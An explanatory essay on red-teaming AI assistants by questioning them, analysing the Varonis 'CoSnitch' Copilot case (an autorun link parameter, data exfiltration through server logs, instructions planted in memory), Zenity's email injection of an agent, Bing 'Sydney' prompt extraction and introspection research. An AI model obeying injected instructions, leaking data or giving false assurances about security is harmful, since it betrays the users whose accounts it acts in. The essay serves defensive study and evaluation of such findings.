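# Getting an AI Assistant to Reveal Its Own Flaws: The Red-Team Method and How to Judge Its Findings

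## How AI assistants are red-teamed, and what questioning them adds

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission or in good faith, to find its flaws before other people do. The term comes from computer security, where a red team plays the adversary so that defenders can see what a real attack would look like. In most red-teaming of AI products, testers send the product hostile input and see what gets through. Another approach, which takes less effort, has developed alongside this one. Testers ask the product about itself (what instructions it runs under, which tools it can use, why a given attack would fail) and then follow up on what the answers suggest.

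Security firms have begun to report flaws that they found by questioning AI assistants. The best-known report, *CoSnitch* (2026) by the data-security firm Varonis, describes how an undocumented link parameter appeared in Microsoft Copilot's explanation of why an attack could not work. Varonis calls the method "meta-hacking". But language models also produce confident falsehoods, including about themselves. How far to trust an assistant's account of itself depends a good deal on whether the model had the facts in its input, which in turn depends on how the developer built the product.

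### The parts of an assistant, and which of them the model can see

A deployed AI assistant is a language model plus a lot of ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems in general as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and says attackers target the weakest part, whether or not it is AI. An assistant usually has these parts:

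| Part | What it does | What the model has of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text by continuing the text it receives | No view of its own code or internal numbers; only what training left behind |
| System prompt | Gives the developer's hidden instructions before the user writes anything | The full text |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code and so on | Names, descriptions and returned results |
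| Connectors | Link the assistant to the user's email, files or calendar | Descriptions, and whatever data a request returns |
| Memory | Carries notes over from earlier conversations | The notes that the software inserts |
| Interface | Presents the web page or app, with its links and buttons | Usually nothing, unless the developer describes it in the prompt |

What a model can "see" is its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, as distinct from the far larger body of text used in training. The window includes the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's software builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and any instructions the developer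 supplies. The model therefore receives the definitions as text and can copy from them when it lists its tools.

That makes the tool list one of the better things to ask about. Anthropic publishes its system prompts but not the tool descriptions, so the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of the descriptions and got a list of 23 named tools (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026).

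Answers to questions about the rest of the product are less reliable. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the prompt that the company published for one of its models on 24 July 2026. The prompt includes the model's name, a list of the company's products and a short account of how two related models were withdrawn and restored in June and July. According to the prompt, this notice is the model's only source of information about those events, which happened after its training data ended, and the model has no further product knowledge or access to documentation. If someone asks that model how the Claude app handles an unusual link, the answer has to come from old training text or guesswork, and its tone may not reveal this.

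Users also see only part of what happens. Anthropic says in the same prompt that its software may add reminders to the model's input when a classifier, a program that flags certain kinds of content, is triggered. It also says that queries from people who selected Claude Fable 5 may be rerouted to Opus 5 for safety reasons, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A tester may therefore be questioning a different model from the one they selected, and its input may include text they didn't write.

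### Attacks, and the part that chance plays

At a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, the hackers' convention in Las Vegas, the organisers gave participants a language model and its model card, which describes what the model does well and badly, and asked them to find flaws the card didn't list. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, invented a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" and asked the model to summarise it. The model wrote a summary and supplied a bill number. His submission, which included 20 prompts of this kind and figures on how often they worked, won the prize for best single submission, and the organisers updated the card with a warning about professional advice.

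The invented bill is a clear example of confabulation, a fluent and confident statement with no basis in fact. Anyone who questions an assistant about its own workings risks getting the same kind of answer, because a question about a made-up setting or parameter has the same form as a question about a made-up law.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce content it is trained to refuse. CSET gives an old example in which the user asks how to build a bomb but disguises the request as a bedtime story like those a grandmother used to tell.

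The victim of a prompt injection is usually the person typing. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page whose writer has hidden an instruction to do something else. The software places the whole page in the context window, and the model may follow the hidden instruction as though the user had written it. Varonis calls this indirect injection; in direct injection, the attacker types the instruction. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. Microsoft (2026) points out that an injection can bias a summariser's text, but can make an agent (an assistant that plans steps and uses tools) take an action, such as sending an email.

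None of these attacks works every time, even when repeated word for word. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software commonly draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different draw early in an answer can change the rest, for example from a refusal to compliance. The input also changes in ways the tester may not notice. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company inserts the current date at the start of each conversation and revises the prompt from time to time. A stored memory or a reroute will also alter the input.

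One refusal therefore shows little about safety, and one success doesn't show how often the attack would work again. An earlier DEF CON challenge, in August 2023, gives a rough idea of how much results vary. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* reports that about 2,200 people attacked eight models, and 15.5% of the conversations ended with a broken rule or a disclosure. These figures pool different models and goals, so the variation isn't due to chance alone. At the later contest, the top tier of prizes required hundreds of samples for each claimed flaw, and Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised testing for the same reason.

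### From hidden prompts to reconnaissance

People first questioned chatbots as a game, to get them to recite their instructions. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside found he could divert GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by telling it to ignore the instructions above and do something else. Simon Willison named the weakness "prompt injection", and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts behind Notion's writing assistant, according to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*.

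The trick became famous in February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group of testers. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) recounts the events. Microsoft announced the product on a Tuesday. On Wednesday, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and write out the text at the start of the document. It produced a list of rules that gave its codename as Sydney and prohibited it from disclosing that name. On Thursday, another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer. By Friday, Liu's prompt had stopped working, but he soon found another that worked. The following Tuesday, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the list was genuine.

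Participants in the DEF CON challenge six months later had no success with that wording. Axios reports that they made 580 attempts to get a chatbot to ignore the previous instruction, and all of them failed.

A recovered system prompt can help a tester decide what to test, because it often shows what the model used to do wrong. Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did what they forbid. Recovering the prompt is only a modest security finding in itself. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), guidance from a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. On this view, the more serious fault lies with a developer who stores passwords in the prompt or lets the model decide who may see what.

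Assistants had more to reveal once they gained tools and access to company data. The dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by an American non-profit, reflect this change. The catalogue's entry on discovering a language model's system information, which covers the system prompt, special characters and keywords for available functions, dates from March 2025. The entry on discovering an agent's configuration followed in September 2025, and its example of an attack is an ordinary question, "What tools do you have access to?" MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, a sub-entry, explains how an attacker can use the answer. A tool that sends email could be used to send out stolen data, and an attacker who learns that the agent can read company files knows it is worth the effort.

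Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives an example of this reconnaissance. The researchers built a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer and forwarded the request to the right employee. The researchers then emailed the inbox as outsiders, with instructions hidden where the request would normally be, and the agent replied with the names of its data sources. A second email got it to list its tools, including an internal Microsoft search tool that the researchers had not connected. Because they had built the agent, they could check most of the answer against the settings they had chosen, which a tester of someone else's product can't do. They reported the problem in February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix in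 April.

Opinions differ on how much such a list matters. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an AI agent, rates the risk from people asking about its tools as low and lists no specific defence against it. That seems reasonable for an agent that takes instructions only from its owner. In the Zenity test, the greater weakness was that a stranger could command the agent by email, but the list also helped the researchers. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how they then used the source names to extract whole customer records.

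### Three ways of revealing a flaw, four grades of support

An assistant can reveal a flaw by describing it, leaking internal data, or acting it out. A description, such as Copilot's remark about the link parameter, is a self-report and may be true or false. A leak is output that contains the data itself, such as Bing Chat's instructions. Behaviour is what the assistant does, regardless of what it says. Zenity's agent showed a flaw by obeying a stranger, and its reply was also a leak, so the same event can reveal a flaw in two ways.

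A leak and a self-report can look identical, because a model can invent a system prompt as easily as it can copy one. Willison's request for an "exact copy" doesn't guarantee that he got one. Anyone who calls an answer a leak needs evidence from outside that answer.

That support comes in four grades. A finding is *asserted* when the only evidence is the assistant's own output, as with Liu's list at first. It is *corroborated* when other evidence agrees, as it did a day later when von Hagen reached the same text by a different route. It is *demonstrated* when a test outside the conversation shows that the flaw works. Zenity's stolen list met that standard when it arrived in an outside mailbox, and a link that runs a prompt by itself would too. It is *confirmed by the maker* when the company acknowledges it, as Microsoft did in both cases.

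Corroboration varies most in strength. Getting the same answer from the same assistant twice is weak evidence, because a model can repeat its mistakes. Agreement from a different model may not settle the matter either, since MITRE notes that different language models have produced the same hallucinated names. Von Hagen's check was stronger than either because he used a different pretext and got the same long text, specific down to the codename, which a model would be unlikely to invent twice.

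A finding doesn't have to meet the grades in order, either. Microsoft confirmed the Bing prompt though no one had shown that it could do harm, and a working attack counts as demonstrated even if the company never confirms it. A maker's confirmation also covers only what it states. A company that ships a fix has accepted that something needed changing, but not necessarily the researchers' whole account of the cause.

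MITRE uses a similar-looking scale, with the labels Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized, and marks both of its discovery entries as Demonstrated. The labels apply to a technique in general, so Demonstrated means that asking an assistant about its configuration has worked somewhere. It doesn't show whether the next assistant's answer is true.

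## Microsoft Copilot names an undocumented link parameter

Varonis found the CoSnitch flaw by testing a partly false answer from Copilot about link parameters, which are pieces of text at the end of a web address that tell a site how to open a page. Search engines, for example, often use one to carry the search term. Copilot's web page accepted a parameter called q, which put a prompt into the input box for the user to submit by pressing Enter. The researchers learned of a second parameter, autorun, from Copilot's answer, which described it as disabled. When they opened a link containing both parameters, the prompt ran as soon as the page opened, which showed that autorun existed but was not disabled.

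An automatic prompt is dangerous because the link opens in a browser where the victim is already signed in. The prompt then has the same access as one the victim types, including to any email, calendar or file storage the victim has connected to Copilot. The victim still has to click the link, and Varonis's claim that the attack needs "no click" applies only to what happens after that.

### From an explanation to a working link

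The researchers began by asking Copilot how to make a prompt run without any user action. Copilot answered that prompts don't run on their own and that the user has to intend them. Varonis had reason to doubt this. In August 2025 it had reported an earlier Copilot flaw, which it named Reprompt, to Microsoft. According to the security site BeyondMachines, the q parameter in that attack both filled in a prompt and ran it when the page loaded.

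So the researchers kept asking, phrasing each question as a natural follow-up. They asked how Copilot's links are built, how deep links work (links that open an app at a particular point), and what happens when a page loads with text already in the input box. Each time Copilot gave a reason why a prompt couldn't run automatically, they asked about that reason. In one of these explanations Copilot mentioned the autorun parameter, which Varonis says the researchers hadn't asked about. It also said what the parameter used to do and which protections had disabled it. The researchers then built the link as described, and the prompt ran.

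Varonis calls Copilot's answers refusals, which is a little misleading because Copilot answered the questions and maintained that the attack couldn't work. Nothing in the account suggests that the researchers had to defeat a safeguard to get the parameter's name, so this wasn't a jailbreak. Varonis also writes that the weakness came out "during normal use", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of deliberate, disguised probing.

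The test bears on each of Copilot's claims differently:

| Copilot's claim | What the working link showed |
|---|---|
| A prompt can't run without the user | False |
| A parameter for running prompts automatically exists | True |
| The parameter used to work | Nothing about the past |
| Protections had disabled it | False at the time of the test; Microsoft may or may not have disabled it earlier |

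PC Gamer describes autorun as a parameter that supposedly no longer worked. Copilot's important mistake was saying it had been disabled. Microsoft might have disabled the parameter and then accidentally restored it in a later update, in which case Copilot's answer was out of date. Or Microsoft might never have disabled it, in which case Copilot confabulated the protections and perhaps the history too. Varonis doesn't establish which happened.

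Copilot's answer identified a real flaw but wrongly suggested that Microsoft had already dealt with it. Nobody could have told from the conversation alone whether to believe the answer or dismiss it as confabulation. The researchers demonstrated the flaw by opening the link.

### How much the working link proves

A link parameter is easier to test than most things about an AI assistant because ordinary software reads it and, unlike a model, usually does the same thing every time. A single success is therefore fairly good evidence, provided that the parameter caused it. A tester can check this by opening two links that differ only in that parameter. According to Varonis, the prompt sits in the box when the link contains only q, and runs when it contains both parameters.

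It doesn't say when the researchers made the comparison, and the date affects what the comparison shows. BeyondMachines dates Microsoft's patch for Reprompt to 13 January 2026, but Varonis had reported CoSnitch by December 2025. If q alone was still running prompts in December, a link with autorun added would have run its prompt whether or not autorun did anything. Microsoft changed q again in February, when it stopped q from putting text directly into the input box, according to Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked*.

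There are innocent explanations. Microsoft may have restricted q for some users before the official patch, or the researchers may have compared the links after January. In either case autorun would still be the cause. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) offers some support. It shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's CVE number, which identifies it in a public list of known security flaws, on 21 January, eight days after the Reprompt patch. This is weak evidence, because a company can reserve numbers in advance. Dated recordings of the two links, opened one after the other, would have settled the point.

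Microsoft confirmed a flaw on 18 August 2026, when it published its advisory under that CVE number. The advisory describes a command injection, meaning that the software failed to neutralise input that could act as a command, and says this led to disclosure of information. Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that users need do nothing, and that nobody had exploited it. The advisory doesn't mention autorun, Copilot's memory or the questioning, and Varonis's report doesn't give the CVE number. However, the dates match, both credit Lior Adar of Varonis, and press accounts such as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* treat the two as describing the same flaw, so there is little doubt that they do.

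Microsoft's advisory marks its confidence in the report as "confirmed" but the maturity of exploit code as "unproven". The second rating looks odd beside Varonis's screenshots, but it doesn't mean that Varonis's link failed. "Unproven" covers flaws with no available exploit code as well as purely theoretical ones, and Microsoft probably chose it because no exploit was public when it filled in the form.

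Besides Adar, Microsoft credits Anshuman Goel, who works at Microsoft, and Spandan Pokhrel, for whom it lists no employer. It doesn't say how either of them found the flaw, or whether all three reported the same route to it. If the other two found autorun by reading the code of Copilot's web page, for example, questioning Copilot was one of several ways to find it. If they also questioned Copilot, the case would have the independent repetition it otherwise lacks.

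### Which Copilot

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Copilot Personal is the consumer assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's email and documents, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers. Varonis names Copilot Personal in the first sentence of its report. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, also identifies the free consumer version, and the United Nations University (UNU) distinguishes it from the other two products. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* notes that Varonis doesn't claim any effect on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

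Other accounts differ. Techzine and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду* (2026) name Microsoft 365 Copilot. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, names both products.

The evidence suggests that the affected product was the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis's link went to copilot.microsoft.com, the consumer assistant's address, and InternetUA gives the same address even though it describes a corporate product. Microsoft lists only "Copilot Web" as affected. Two of the dissenting accounts, from Techzine and InternetUA, are not independent of each other, because both credit a report in Ars Technica, InternetUA at second hand. The OECD entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

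Varonis contributed to the confusion between the consumer and enterprise versions of Copilot. It tested a consumer product, but its report warns about data leaving enterprises and about enterprise users who connect Gmail to Copilot. Varonis had also found a flaw called SearchLeak earlier in the year. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak affected the enterprise product, while Reprompt affected Copilot Personal. A company can still lose data through the consumer version if an employee connects a work account to it, but that doesn't make Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerable to this link.

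### Data sent out, and instructions written into memory

CoSnitch is Varonis's name for three flaws, and autorun is the first. The second combined two intended features of Copilot: searching a connected mailbox and opening a web page to summarise it. An attacker could use a prompt to make Copilot find something in the mailbox, add it to the address of a page on the attacker's server, and summarise that page. Servers normally log the address of every page requested, so the attacker could read the data in the log.

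In the example Varonis describes in most detail, the data was the address of whoever sent the latest email. Screenshots from another run show Copilot retrieving an email with a password in it. The researchers say the prompt kept running even if the victim closed the page right after it loaded.

The third flaw worked through a web page instead of a special link. The researchers published a page with instructions that a human reader wouldn't see, and a user asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text in its memory. Changing the password or signing out didn't remove the text. Varonis says at one point that it persists "forever", but elsewhere that the user can delete it in the memory settings. In one test, text planted this way led Copilot to tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

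It is unclear whether questioning Copilot also revealed these two flaws. Varonis credits meta-hacking with uncovering CoSnitch as a whole and writes that Copilot surfaced its own "vulnerabilities", in the plural. But it describes the questioning only up to the point where the autorun link works. For these two flaws, it explains how the attack works and what came out, but reports no questions to Copilot that led to them.

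Both techniques were already known, too. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how data left Copilot through its requests for web pages in the earlier attack. *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history that way. Reprompt needed no connected apps, as BeyondMachines notes, so CoSnitch mostly added access to the mailbox and other connected services.

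Hiding instructions in material that a user asks Copilot to summarise is an even older technique. At DEF CON in 2024, the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack in which a request to summarise an email triggered data theft. Willison's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* quotes part of the hidden text, which was disguised as a correction to the user's earlier instructions. This evidence suggests that the researchers found the autorun parameter by questioning Copilot and added the rest from techniques that they and others had used before.

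The second and third flaws also need a different kind of evidence from the first. After ordinary software starts a prompt, the attack still depends on the model following it, which may not happen every time. A screenshot shows that Copilot followed the prompt at least once. An attacker would want to know the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work under stated conditions, but Varonis reports none for either flaw.

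A smaller gap concerns Copilot's internal steps. Varonis lists them for the memory attack, including a named function that saves the note. Researchers outside Microsoft can see a request reach their own server, read Copilot's reply and find the new note in the memory settings, but they can't ordinarily see which function Copilot called. The list may be an illustration or a reasonable inference. If it came from Copilot's own description, it is a self-report and needs checking like any other.

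### What the account leaves out

Varonis shows one screenshot of the questioning but doesn't publish the full conversation, so readers can't rule out that the researchers used the word "autorun", or something close to it, before Copilot did. Language models readily pick up a user's term and elaborate on it. The researchers say Copilot raised the parameter unprompted, which is evidence against this explanation, but a transcript would let other people check.

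According to the screenshot's caption, Copilot listed "the exact parameters that were disabled", but the report discusses only one parameter that Copilot described as disabled. If Copilot listed several, the reader would want to know whether the researchers tried the others and what happened.

The strength of the evidence from a working parameter name depends heavily on how many names the researchers tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a plausible name invented by a model has a 2% chance of being a real parameter that works. If the researchers tried one name and it worked, luck is a poor explanation. If they tried thirty, the chance of at least one lucky hit is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, under the simplifying assumption that the tries are independent. The same success could therefore be strong evidence that Copilot had real information, or hardly any. Varonis doesn't say how many names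 Copilot offered, how many the researchers tried or how many conversations they held.

It also doesn't say whether Copilot gave the same name when asked again in a fresh conversation. A recurring name would suggest a stable source, such as training text or an instruction in the prompt, but it wouldn't prove that the parameter worked.

Nobody outside Microsoft can now fill these gaps by repeating the experiment. TechRadar reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers and didn't explain it, so the old link no longer works. The questioning is also harder to repeat, because the word "autorun" has appeared in news stories about Copilot since August 2026. An assistant can find those stories with a web search, and later models may be trained on them, so if Copilot gives a tester the name today, it may only be repeating Varonis's report.

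### Where the name could have come from

Varonis explains its success by saying that the AI's reasoning brought hidden internals to the surface. UNU compares this to a burglar who asks a homeowner why the security system can't be beaten and gets a description of how it works. A homeowner has seen the alarm, though, and nobody has established that Copilot's model had any information about autorun. Without that information, reasoning could only produce a guess at the name of a setting in somebody else's software.

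The name may have come from training data. "Undocumented" means only that Microsoft hadn't published an explanation of the parameter, so other people may have written about it. People who build browser shortcuts or read the code of web pages often post such names on forums. A model trained on an old post might well describe the parameter as something that used to work, especially if a later comment complained that it had stopped. A public page that names the parameter and is older than the researchers' conversation would support this explanation. So would an earlier version of the same model, if it produced the name without web access.

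Copilot can also search the web while it answers, so it could have found that kind of post then. A full record of the conversation would be enough to check this, because it would show any search and the text it returned. The researchers could also have asked the same questions with search turned off before the report appeared. If Copilot had no longer given the name, search would have been the likely source.

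Hidden instructions seem less likely, because a developer has little reason to tell a model about the switches on a web page. But one version of this idea fits the facts rather well. If Microsoft had added a note saying that autorun was disabled, so that the model could answer users' questions about automatic prompts, Copilot would have given an answer much like the one the researchers got, including the mistake. Identical wording from separate accounts would support this explanation, and Microsoft could confirm it or rule it out by checking the prompt in use at the time.

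The last possibility is a lucky guess. "Autorun" is an obvious name for a switch that makes something run automatically. Microsoft also used it for the Windows feature that started a program when the user inserted a disc, and later restricted that feature for security reasons. A model with no information about the Copilot parameter could easily have invented a similarly detailed and plausible history, in which the feature once worked and the company then shut it off. There is no evidence that this happened.

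The researchers could have tested whether Copilot was guessing by asking it about parameters they had made up. If it also described how those had behaved in the past and what protections they had, its detail about autorun would be very weak evidence. The invented Nevada bill at DEF CON worked on the same principle.

Of the four explanations, old public text (from training or from a search) most naturally explains an answer with the right name and the wrong status. A guess explains it about as well if Copilot produced a long list of names, but Varonis doesn't report how long the list was. Microsoft is in the best position to find out, if it kept a record of the model's input during the conversation. According to Techzine, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that it continuously updates its protections, which doesn't answer the question.

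People outside the company can still look for archived copies of Copilot's page, because a web page sends code to every visitor's browser and archives sometimes keep it. If copies from before December 2025 contain the parameter's name, the parameter was never a secret, however it reached the model.

### How new the method is, and how far it extends

The source of the parameter's name doesn't affect the flaw itself, since the link worked either way. But it matters a good deal for Varonis's two larger claims, that meta-hacking is "novel" and that it applies to "any agentic platform" with a natural-language interface.

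People had been talking assistants into describing themselves for years. After his success with Bing Chat in 2023, Marvin von Hagen used much the same pretext to get GitHub Copilot Chat's hidden instructions. Willison notes in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt* that they included an instruction not to reveal them. Bargury's material from 2024 includes the system prompt of Microsoft's Copilot. Willison recounts that the assistant gave it out in a simple cipher, even though it had said it must refuse to discuss its instructions. By 2025 MITRE's catalogue had entries for the practice.

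CoSnitch differs from these cases in what the researchers were after. Von Hagen and Bargury recovered text that was in the model's context. Varonis got the name of a switch in the surrounding web software, which the model may never have seen, by asking about Copilot's reasons for calling an attack impossible. That is a useful variation on the older technique, although asking an assistant about itself and trying to get past its first answer were not new.

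Varonis's claim that the method applies to "any agentic platform" is true but uninformative if it means only that a tester can put such questions to any assistant that accepts ordinary language. The stronger meaning is that the questions will reveal real flaws in other products, and Varonis supports this with only one parameter in one product. Expert Insights attributes the claim to Varonis and adds nothing further. TechRadar repeats the suggestion that other models may be open to the method but gives no second case.

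The published record also probably makes the method look more reliable than it is, because security firms have much more reason to publish conversations that led to a flaw than ones that led nowhere. A study that chose its assistants in advance and reported the results for all of them, including those whose answers proved false, would provide better evidence for the stronger claim.

Success with other products should depend on what information the model has about them. Its answers may contain real leads if forums discuss the product's links and settings, or if the developer has put product documentation in the prompt, but otherwise they will be guesses.

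Guesses can still help an attacker. Trying a parameter name takes seconds, so a few minutes of conversation are worthwhile if they produce fifty names and one is real. But an assistant that guesses is doing the same job as existing security software, which tries long lists of common parameter names against a website to see whether any has an effect, rather than exposing its internals. An experiment could test whether an assistant's suggestions work better than such a list by giving both the same product and the same number of tries. Varonis reports no such comparison.

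## Claude describes its own architecture

Max Andreacchi, a consultant at the security firm SpecterOps, spent an evening after DEF CON in the summer of 2025 asking Claude about itself. Claude told him about a second Claude that users couldn't reach directly. He published the story the following March in SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), where he calls it the "Dual-Claude Phenomenon" and, more cautiously, a "possible disclosure" of Claude's internal architecture.

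The second Claude was a real product feature. Anthropic had announced it in June 2025 and had given the model instructions for using it, so the case doesn't demonstrate a flaw. It is still worth studying because other people's work can be used to check many of Claude's answers and to work out where the model could have got them.

### One function and two Claudes

Andreacchi says he used the least sophisticated method available, which was to ask. He first tested whether Claude would give out the public internet address of the infrastructure it ran on. Claude gave him an address, and he counts this as a success, though he doesn't say what he checked it against. He then sympathised with Claude about its lack of insight into itself. Claude replied that when it wrote text in a particular format, "external actions" happened and results came back, which is a fair description of a tool call.

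When he asked for more, Claude listed its functions, including an analysis tool that ran JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in a "browser-like environment". He had Claude run code there and study the error messages. While doing this, Claude mentioned a function called window.claude.complete. Claude tried it, and what seemed to be another Claude replied.

Andreacchi had one Claude, which he named Claude 1, interview another, which he named Claude 2. Claude 1 reported that Claude 2 was the model Claude Sonnet 4, had knowledge up to January 2025, had no tools and kept no memory between calls. It described Claude 2 as an "optional specialized reasoning engine". At the end, Andreacchi told Claude 1 to explain the arrangement to Claude 2 and ask about working together, and Claude 2 suggested five kinds of joint work.

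He calls the model he questioned "Sonnet 4.1", but Anthropic released no model by that name. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed every publicly released model, including Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Neither that list nor the December 2026 version includes a Sonnet 4.1. He was most likely using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 and combined their names. Anthropic has since retired both, which makes the conversation hard to repeat.

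In June 2025 Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* announced that artifacts, small apps that Claude writes for a user, could now send their own requests to Claude. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, identified window.claude.complete as the function that sends these requests, noted that it also worked in the analysis tool, and used it to build a translation app. He also got Claude to output Anthropic's instructions for the function, which he posted as *Claude.md*. In them, Anthropic tells Claude that the function sends requests to a Claude API (an interface for programs rather than people), that Claude can use it for "sub-Claude orchestration", and that Claude has no memory between requests.

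Andreacchi lists several things that he says Anthropic's public documentation didn't disclose, including the two-Claude arrangement, how the two communicate and the sandboxing. He may be right about the official documentation, but Willison had already published most of the substance that June.

### What he checked

Andreacchi worried that Claude was making things up, so he repeated the test in several separate chats, at a time when Claude carried no memory between chats. After the first round, though, he opened the chats by mentioning window.claude.complete, which he says Anthropic had documented. Those later chats show that Claude tends to draw the same conclusion when given the name, but not whether it would have produced the name unprompted.

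He also asked Claude 1 to make sure that it wasn't talking to itself, and Claude 1 ran more code to check. The code's output is better evidence than another answer from Claude 1 would have been, because ordinary software produces it, so the model didn't simply write any reply that appears there. But Claude 1 designed the test and interpreted the result, and its interpretations weren't always good. At one point it concluded that messages went only from Claude 1 to Claude 2, and Andreacchi had to point out that it had been receiving replies all along.

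Andreacchi could probably have checked Claude's description outside the conversation. Web browsers come with developer tools that list the requests a page sends. Willison used Firefox's when Anthropic updated the feature, and confirmed that Anthropic had replaced the browser's standard function for making web requests with its own (*Reverse engineering some updates to Claude*, 2025). If the analysis tool ran in Andreacchi's browser, as Claude's description suggests, the developer tools could have shown a request to Anthropic's servers each time Claude 1 consulted Claude 2.

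Andreacchi does not mention reporting this to Anthropic or receiving a reply. There may have been little to report, since the function did what Anthropic had announced.

### Where the answers came from

A model can answer a question about itself using the text in its context window, what it learned in training, and possibly some access to its own computation. Training is very unlikely to be the source of the function's name. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the training data for the Claude 4 models available that summer ran to March 2025, three months before the launch. The name therefore most likely reached Claude as text in its context. Claude either read it in its instructions, as it had when Willison asked, or found it by running code that listed what the environment contained.

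Other answers had different origins, and outside evidence supports them to different degrees:

| What the two Claudes reported | Likely source | Evidence from outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs in a sandboxed browser environment | Tool instructions and error messages | Willison describes a similar sandbox for artifacts |
| A function sends prompts to another Claude | Tool instructions or the code's output | Anthropic's announcement |
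| Claude 2 keeps no memory between calls | Tool instructions | The text Willison recovered agrees |
| Claude 2 is Sonnet 4 | Tool instructions, or a good guess | Instructions Willison recovered in July 2025 specify Sonnet 4 for artifacts |
| Claude 2's replies go to a person using an app | Training | False: they went back to Claude 1's code |
| Claude 2 is a "specialized reasoning engine" | Claude 1's own gloss | None |

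Claude 2's mistake is the most instructive. It received only a message, with no information about where it came from. Most people who write to Claude use an app, so Claude 2 confabulated that context and answered as if it were in an app conversation.

The name in the Sonnet 4 row may have come from Claude 1's instructions, in which case the interview added nothing, because Claude 2 may not have known which model it was. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison describes asking Claude Opus 4 which model it was through the API, without the app's system prompt to supply the name. It answered only that it was Claude, an AI assistant from Anthropic. One question to a different model can't establish whether Claude 2 knew its own name. The January 2025 date doesn't identify the model either, because Anthropic gives it as the limit of reliable knowledge for Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus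 4.1.

Claude didn't need to look inside itself for anything it got right that evening. Finding out whether a model can do so at all takes experiments. Conversation is a poor way to study the question because language models train on a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not these correspond to anything inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological work from the 1970s onwards in which people, too, confidently gave invented explanations of their own behaviour.

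### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Researchers usually look for "privileged access", knowledge of oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows they are hungry without watching how they behave. An accurate answer isn't enough to show privileged access, because the model may have inferred the answer from evidence that anyone could use.

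One example is temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly judge its own temperature, which seems to meet both conditions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with other models' judgments from the same prompt and sentence. The model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others. Asking for a "factual" sentence was enough to make a model report a low temperature, whatever the setting was.

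Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result earlier, in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example what the second character of their answer to a half-finished sentence would be. They then ran the model on that sentence and checked the prediction. Before being trained to do this, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

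The comparison with an outsider came next. Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first one, and tested both on new tasks:

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

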